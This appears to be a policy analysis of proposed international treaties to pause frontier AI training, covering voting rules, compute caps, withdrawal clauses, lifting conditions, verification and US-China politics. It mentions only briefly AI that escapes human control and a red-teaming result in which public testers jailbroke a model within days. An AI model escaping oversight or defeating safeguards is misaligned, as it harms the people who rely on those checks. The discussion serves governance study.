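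The drafters want almost every country to join, but only the two council members, the United States and China, would have a vote. The other parties can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them, and an amendment takes effect for everyone once both members agree. The United States and China could therefore lift the pause even if every other party objected, and either one could block a decision to lift it that all the other parties supported.

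Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to consent. Other governments may find it hard to accept, because they would have to submit their chips to inspection without any say in when the restrictions end. The council can add members, but each would bring another veto. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a sound proposal to lift the pause, a council of two would adopt it 64 per cent of the time and a council of five only 33 per cent.

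The veto also applies to lowering the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and one government prefers 10^25 while the other prefers 10^23. Each can block the other's change, so the cap stays at 10^24. If both governments cut their preferred caps to a third each year to keep up with better training methods, the more permissive one will want a cap below 10^24 after just over two years. By then, matching a model trained at the cap would take roughly ten times as much compute with the old methods.

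The paper deals with this partly by restricting research into more efficient training. It also lets the head of the technical body change the caps immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval to stay in force. The book draft has the same clause, with approval by majority vote.

The emergency clause has two weaknesses. If the technical body lowers the cap after an alarming discovery, either government can restore the old cap by withholding its approval for 30 days. An emergency cut would be safer if it lasted until both governments agreed to end it. The clause also covers "changes" to the caps, which could include increases. A director-general might argue for an increase on the grounds that a rival outside the agreement was catching up, for example.

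An emergency increase in the cap could allow a great deal of training in 30 days. The drafts measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second. Running at half that speed, 100,000 of these chips would complete about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, roughly 130 times the cap, and restoring the cap afterwards would not undo the training. Under the paper's draft, either government could stop such an increase with a quick veto, but under the book's draft no single government could. Both drafts could avoid the problem by allowing the emergency power only to lower the cap.

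The technical body can also grant exemptions from the cap, unless either of the two governments vetoes them. The clause has no end date, so an exemption would continue until someone ended it. The research exemption in the whaling convention works the same way.

The paper is stricter than the book draft on runs below the cap. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so it cannot go ahead if either one fails to respond. But the paper makes surprise inspections of suspected sites harder to order. It requires consensus, where the book draft required a simple majority, so each of the two governments can refuse an inspection of its own sites. The paper relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

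All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but only the council can change the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues kept the caps and the two-member council in the shorter version of their paper, which they presented at a conference in 2026. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the same voting rules.

### Leaving without the chips

Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration and let a government withdraw on 12 months' notice under the "extraordinary events" clause common in arms treaties. They add a new requirement that, during those 12 months, the departing government hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025). After withdrawing, it remains a legitimate target for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if it appears to be building superintelligence.

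Japan could keep its whaling ships when it left the whaling commission, but a government that obeyed the withdrawal clause in these drafts would lose the means to resume frontier AI training. It would therefore gain almost nothing by leaving. But the clause works only if a government that has already decided to leave cooperates for another year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for it. They mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or hardware that stops working unless several governments keep renewing its licence.

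### Conditions without a judge

MIRI's drafts specify who can lift the pause, but their articles contain no test for when to do it. In the body of the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
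- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single AI development project under global monitoring.

They add that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power, and that the details are open to debate. Nobody is responsible for certifying that any of this has happened.

In a July 2026 paper on how such agreements should end, Finke writes that the question "has received little attention" because the first drafters concentrated on the restrictions. He reports that some people see the lack of consensus on an ending as an obstacle to any agreement. His criticism applies to the conditions for lifting a pause in MIRI's drafts, but not to the procedure. Leaving the conditions open may be reasonable, since a test written now could measure the wrong thing. But a government deciding whether to join then cannot tell what would end the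 pause, and one that only wants to hold back a rival can always say that the science is not ready.

The best-known test for lifting a prohibition comes from a public statement from October 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed the statement, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition could end only if both conditions were met.

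The test would need much more detail to work as treaty language. It does not specify which scientists count, how many may dissent, or whether the public in every country has to agree. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI risks and remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. If so, the first condition could keep a prohibition in place for a long time. Public support is easier to measure with polls, but the results can swing after one accident or medical breakthrough and are hard to compare between a democracy and a one-party state.

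### Finke's five-year pause

None of the past treaties in Finke's survey includes a test for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Drafters who want an AI pause to end once it has succeeded therefore have little precedent to follow.

He assumes a cap on training computation and separates "relaxation conditions", which raise it, from "termination conditions", which end the agreement. He then judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance:

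1. Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether something similar has worked before.

| What loosens the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
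|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

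The grades are one researcher's judgment, but they reflect a real problem. The only condition graded high for accuracy is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, and it is harder to verify than a date. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the test was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A lifting condition that relied on the first result would have been met too early, so a treaty would have to specify who does the testing and for how long.

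An incident count is easier to check but also easier to manipulate, since someone who wanted to keep the pause could cause an incident. A period without incidents under the cap would also reveal little about the larger models governments were thinking of allowing. An expert council could forecast the chance of human extinction with and without the pause, but governments might weigh unemployment or other harms differently from the experts and resent being bound by the forecast.

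Finke postpones the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

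He does not say what happens if they agree on neither the conditions nor the extension. He probably means that the pause would end, because he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years" and an extension needs a further decision. That would make it an expiring ban, like the one on digital duties. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every set of conditions and then refuse the extension.

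An extension is less likely when more governments must agree to it. Finke assumes that NATO's 32 members and China sign. If each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an extension, independently of the others, the chance that all 33 agree is about 51 per cent. He suggests allowing a smaller group of signatories to approve the conditions. If an extension also required only the United States and China to agree, the chance would be 96 per cent, though either could still end the pause. He also notes that developers who expect a pause to expire can spend its last years preparing to scale up.

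One added sentence would reverse the default by keeping the cap in force until the parties adopt relaxation conditions. Governments that wanted to train would then have a reason to negotiate seriously, but some might refuse to sign. Finke ranks sovereignty second for this reason, since he assumes the signatories cannot physically stop one another from training.

The same assumption explains Finke's short notice period. A government could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

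### Agencies, coalitions and conditional pauses

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP and requires the parties to review it at least once a year. A future agency would adjust the cap and could lift it if there were "compelling evidence" that the agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Because the agency would also do the research, it would be judging its own work when deciding whether to lift the cap.

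In Miotti's draft treaty, the agency that would adjust the cap on training computation does not exist when the treaty takes effect. Governments promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. If those talks stall, the cap stays and nobody has clear authority to raise it, or to lower it as methods improve. Even if the cap were lifted, another paragraph would still ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computation they take, and the draft gives the agency no explicit power over that ban.

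The campaign group PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. PauseAI (2024) would allow training above 10^25 FLOP only if developers can guarantee safety, and accepts that they may never be able to. An international agency would approve large training runs. PauseAI (2025) adds that the treaty-making process should be "impervious to vetoes by any single country", while still involving the United States and China.

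PauseAI (2026) instead gives a veto to groups of countries. A "sufficiently large coalition" could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, or object to the instructions and values its developers had given it. The strength of the veto depends on how many countries count as "sufficiently large", which the proposal does not specify. If it meant a quarter of the UN's 193 members, 49 governments could block a deployment, and most of them would have no AI industry. The veto covers deployment rather than training, so it would not stop a developer from creating the system. Scher and colleagues argue that a pause has to take effect before such a system is created, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of dangerous models as well as their training.

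*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would instead let developers keep training above a computation threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability.

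*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues for waiting because many people consider an immediate global pause politically unacceptable when the most dangerous systems may still be far off. Governments would probably find a conditional treaty easier to sign. But disagreement among the institutes would presumably let training continue, so the members who wanted a pause would have to persuade the others each time. The table omits the treaty because it starts without a pause.

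| Proposal | Default outcome | Lifting threshold | Who votes | Exit | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, September 2025 | Cap stays | Simple majority of those voting, after 24 hours without consensus | Council of 15 governments | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | None |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Cap stays; emergency changes lapse after 30 days | Consensus | United States and China at first | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | Suggestions in the paper, none in the articles |
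| Finke, 2026 | Pause probably ends after five years | None, since continuing it takes agreement | All parties, or a chosen group | Four months' notice after extraordinary events | To be written during the first five years |
| Miotti, 2023 | Cap stays | No voting rule | A future agency | Withdrawal allowed | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build advanced AI safely |
| PauseAI, 2025 version | Cap stays | No voting rule | A new agency | No terms given | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
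| October 2025 statement | Prohibition stays | No voting rule | Nobody named | No terms given | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |

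## Whether a pause on frontier AI training would hold

A council of two governments that decides by consensus, as in MIRI's November 2025 draft, passes the first three checks: deadlock keeps the cap on training in force, lifting the cap requires both votes, and neither the United States nor China can add members without the other's consent. It may not pass the fourth, because either government could leave the agreement, or stay in it and train in secret.

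A pause could instead copy the whaling commission's voting system and require a three-quarters majority to lift the cap. But the United States and China would have only two of perhaps a hundred votes, and their departures would matter most.

### What a voting rule can hold in place

The risk that a vote lifts the pause differs from the risk that a member leaves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the two powers has a 10 per cent chance every year of turning against the pause for good, independently of the other. After five years, each has a 59 per cent chance of still supporting it (0.9 to the power of 5) and a 41 per cent chance of having turned. The chance that both have turned, so that a vote could lift the pause, is 17 per cent (0.41 × 0.41). The chance that at least one has turned, and might leave, is 65 per cent (1 − 0.59 × 0.59).

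In the 48 per cent of cases between those two figures, one government wants to resume training and the other opposes this. A pause that had to be renewed by consensus after five years would end in all of these cases. A standing ban would stay legally in force, but the government that wants to resume could still leave. If its departure ends the pause for both and it always leaves, the pause fails 65 per cent of the time under either rule. With a standing ban, the figure falls to 41 per cent if it leaves half the time and 22 per cent if it leaves one time in ten. Once lifting the ban takes consensus, drafters can gain more by deterring departure than by increasing the number of votes needed to lift it.

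Adding governments to the council makes a vote to end the pause harder to win, but it also adds members that could leave. The table assumes that each member could train frontier models and has the same 10 per cent chance each year of turning against the pause.

| Governments on the council | All have turned after five years | At least one has turned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 65% |
| 3 | 7% | 79% |
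| 5 | 1% | 93% |

Real governments would not turn against the pause independently. One might turn because it suspects the other of cheating, or both might turn after the same breakthrough or recession. If the two powers always turned together, both figures in the first row would be 41 per cent.

In a body of 100 states with the same yearly chance of turning against the pause, an average of about 41 would have turned after five years. The chance that 75 had turned, enough to end the pause, would be far below one in a million, and the average would not reach 75 for about 13 years. States vote in blocs, so the true chance of reaching 75 within five years is higher, but even the pro-whaling side never got much past half the votes in forty years. There would still be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the two leading AI powers had turned after five years. That government would have almost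 no prospect of winning a vote to end the pause, so it would have more reason to leave than it would on a council of two.

Requiring a supermajority or consensus to lift a pause can keep it in force when members deadlock, when one country changes government, or when opponents recruit new members to vote against it. A government that wants to train frontier AI can still leave the agreement.

### How a fixed cap weakens

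The pause could also fail even if every member complied. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an unchanged cap allows 32 times as much effective training after five years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a faster fall, of two-thirds a year.

The rate may have risen since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a METR study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR measured capabilities rather than computing needs, so the last row of the table is only a guess at what would follow if efficiency gains had also doubled in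 speed.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Effective training allowed after five years | When a run at 10^24 FLOP could match a model that takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| One half (illustration) | 32 times as much | After 6.6 years |
| Two thirds (2025 estimate) | 243 times as much | After 4.2 years |
| Eight ninths (twice as fast) | About 59,000 times as much | After 2.1 years |

The last column uses 10^26 FLOP because of a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models released this year, including some at the frontier, took less than that to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, a California safety law,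 but since June it has recommended a threshold ten times lower, 10^25.

Tightening the cap takes the same consensus as loosening it. A council of two would have to halve the cap every year to offset even the slowest rate in the table. If each cut had a 90 per cent chance of winning both votes, the council would have only a 59 per cent chance of making all five cuts on time.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model needed less computation than earlier ones to reach a given score on a set of tests. They point to the European Commission, which can update the EU's computation threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. On a council of two, either government could still veto the panel's advice.

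Drafters could get round this veto by writing yearly cuts to the cap into the treaty and requiring both governments to agree before a cut is cancelled. The cap would then keep falling if the governments deadlocked. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that halved every year would fall to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. Governments might refuse to sign such a schedule, because it would gradually block research that nobody considers dangerous.

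### Banning the research

MIRI's drafts would prohibit research into more efficient training to slow the erosion. In a talk about the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained that AI progress comes from both chips and algorithms. If governments restricted only one, the other would continue to improve.

His precedents for banning research were governments' bans on biological weapons work and the US Atomic Energy Act, which treats some nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. But he called checking compliance with the ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points. A few people can develop a better training method with small experiments that the cap allows, whereas a biological weapons programme needs a laboratory.

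AI systems can now do part of this research, which makes the ban harder to enforce than it looked in 2025. The drafts let companies keep running existing models. Scher said this was acceptable as long as nobody had trained a dangerous one, and that the limit would otherwise have to be set elsewhere. If METR is right about what AI contributes at Anthropic, a pause that began today would also have to restrict what people may ask existing models to do.

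The research ban could also hide the advances it is meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues' panel would learn about better methods from new models that used less computation. Under a ban, anyone who found such a method would have good reason to keep it secret, so the panel might see no progress and leave the cap unchanged.

### Where the whaling comparison breaks down

A pause on AI training would be more like the nuclear test moratorium than the whaling ban, since each power would hold back partly because its rival did.

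Scher sees one difference that favours a pause. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to leave the pause first, but one that expected to control the system would see a large advantage in doing so, especially if its rival kept to the pause. The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on whether both governments kept believing in the danger, and a few years without incident under the cap might weaken that belief.

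Investment in AI is also growing, whereas demand for whale meat was already falling when the moratorium began and kept falling. Scher compared AI with the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Because the first figure is annual sales and the second is a company's share value, Scher put the true gap at very roughly 30 times. It has probably widened since. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies could still sell their existing models during a pause, which would soften the loss, but their investors bought shares expecting growth.

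Outsiders were a minor problem for the whaling ban, because a new whaling fleet would have threatened whales but not the ban's members. Under a pause, any country or company outside the agreement could catch up with the members. The best evidence on how fast this happens comes from China's efforts to catch up with the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones, for example by training on the output of American models. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese companies.

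If the leaders stopped, followers would slow down because they would have nothing new to copy, but they would not stop. Suppose an outsider had a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power and never bought another chip. If the computation needed to match the leaders' old level halved every year, the outsider would reach that level in four years. If it fell by two thirds every year, the outsider would take about two and a half. An agreement between the United States and China would bring in the two countries with the leading developers, and tight control of chip sales could hold others back, but a pause meant to last decades would need most of the world to join.

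### What inspectors could check

Whether the United States or China stayed in a pause would depend partly on how well it could monitor the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the two countries might check each other. Inspectors could begin immediately with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed.

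It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart discuss several methods:

- Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work that a data centre had declared and compare the results. This needs a separate data centre that both governments trust with their secrets.
- They could slow the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still answer users' questions, but could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run.
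- Engineers could attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to record or restrict its work. Scher and Thiergart thought one version might take less than two years to design and test.

They concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, if those governments were willing to let inspectors in. But most of the technical methods needed years of development, and in August 2025 Scher said the research was still at an early stage.

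Large data centres would be hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, so 50,000 use as much as a sizeable town. Scher also estimated that about three factories make the main component of nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they left. He was much less sure about finding small data centres.

Small sites matter because MIRI's cap, 10^24 FLOP, is low. At half of an H100's maximum speed, the rate assumed for the drafts' emergency clause, 5,000 chips would reach the cap in about five days and 128 chips in about six months. If better methods forced the council to cut the cap to a thirty-second of its original level, 128 chips would reach it in six days. Each cut would also make verification harder, because inspectors would have to watch smaller sites.

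Some critics think the problem can't be solved. The security researcher Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nobody can inspect a model as they would a nuclear reactor, and that neither power would stop without proof that the other had. His first point is weaker than it sounds, since inspectors would mostly watch chips, which are physical objects. But he notes that the Chinese firm SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips within a year of American controls meant to prevent it. The three factories could become ten, and some might be in countries that refused inspections.

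Verification could be imperfect as long as each side could detect cheating early enough to respond before the cheater gained a decisive lead. With today's methods, that seems achievable for a very large training run but doubtful for one spread across many small sites.

### What the two governments want

Neither government has endorsed a pause. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

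China's government talks more readily about shared limits. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But the state-run newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted tighter restrictions on chip sales to China alongside the slowdown and insisted that China must not overtake the democracies, so the criticism had some basis. China has little reason to accept a pause designed to preserve an American lead.

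The two governments have agreed on smaller steps. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue is meant to cover methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that neither government put this in a written statement. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

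These are close to the measures Amir recommends in place of a pause. He argues that a country benefits from human control over its weapons and from a crisis line whatever its rival does, so neither requires much trust. By the same reasoning, the agreements are weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit it might regret if the other cheated. They could still help later, because governments that share testing methods and incident reports are more likely to agree about the danger.

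The United States is less likely to accept a pause run by a body with wide membership. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-expert scientific panel on AI, AP reported. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", and added that authoritarian governments might influence them.

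With 119 votes cast, a three-quarters rule would have required 90, so supporters had 27 to spare. If the same states had split the same way on lifting a ban, the United States would have needed 88 opponents to change sides. Many governments that want a scientific report would oppose a pause, so the vote doesn't predict how they would vote on one. But it shows how isolated the United States could be in such a body. The United States voted against a panel that can only study AI, and it would be far less likely to let a similar majority decide when its companies may train AI models.

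American officials might slow their own developers if they felt far enough ahead. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. The ChinaTalk article argues that the United States has more room to slow down than most people think, because slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Her argument fits the events of 2026 better, since the US government tightened chip controls and still refused to slow down.

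### Who would move the companies' limits

The leading developers have gone further than their governments. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can monitor the model.

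The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The proposal also does not name anyone to decide whether a safeguard is adequate. Altman and Brockman write that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but society has no procedure for voting on this. As things stand, each company would judge its own safeguards, and a company that judged them leniently would set the pace for the rest.

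Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity captures only the first stage of training. Developers can make a model much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149 on an index of general ability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan proposes combining several tests with outside auditors working inside the companies. This would make a limit harder to evade but leave more room to argue about whether a company had crossed it.

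In an essay published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called for a US law that would let regulators block training above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Of the companies' proposals, Amodei's is the clearest about who would decide, but it covers only one country, and a later government could appoint more lenient regulators.

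In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the independent blog Tech Trenches, objected that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends and that nobody outside the company can confirm the dates. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since it had also told investors about a delay. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September and has complained that it did so without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

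Six companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September, but Trump called it only "morally binding", and no one can enforce it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. If it did, the ban would continue until Congress passed another law to end it, which would require the support of the House, the Senate and usually the president. But the ban would bind only the United States, and a single election could bring in a majority for repeal.

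According to Scientific American, Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The best known of these, between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasted more than thirty years and ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Thirty years would be a good result for a pause, but the withdrawal shows how quickly a treaty between two powers can end.

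### The case against a durable pause

A pause that is hard to lift could last long enough to do harm. Companies could keep offering their existing models, so the loss would be the discoveries, especially in medicine, that better models would have led to. OpenAI also argues that defending against cyberattacks requires more capable AI. Nobody can measure these losses in advance, and they would grow each year the pause lasted.

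Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. This supports a delay of that length, but does not by itself justify a rule that could keep training stopped for as long as the whaling ban has lasted.

The council would also be acting on old evidence. Drafters have to choose a cap and a threshold now, and the best choice will change as researchers learn more. In the two-power illustration, one government might turn against the pause because it has seen good evidence that larger models are safe, while the other holds out because the pause suits it. The consensus rule would protect the pause just as firmly in that case. A pause also makes some of the evidence harder to get, because researchers cannot study the larger models that the cap forbids.

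The two governments on the council would gain a great deal of power over the others, and could together exempt their own projects. Other governments accepted a similar division in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they kept a say in whether to extend it. A council with more members would spread the power more widely, but the United States has shown that it dislikes such councils.

Forethought has sketched a much shorter pause that avoids some of these problems. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once an expert panel judged that AI was about to speed up technological progress dramatically. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention on what to do next, and the convention could extend the pause. Forethought thinks the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because it would not take part otherwise.

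A leader more than a month ahead would lose little from a one-month pause, and a government that expects to train again soon has less reason to cheat. But training would resume by default, and any extension would need agreement just when the leader had the most to gain from resuming. A month would also give safety researchers little time. It would be useful mainly for negotiating a longer agreement, and in that time delegates would have to settle what happens if a later vote fails, how large a majority can lift the pause, and how a country can withdraw.
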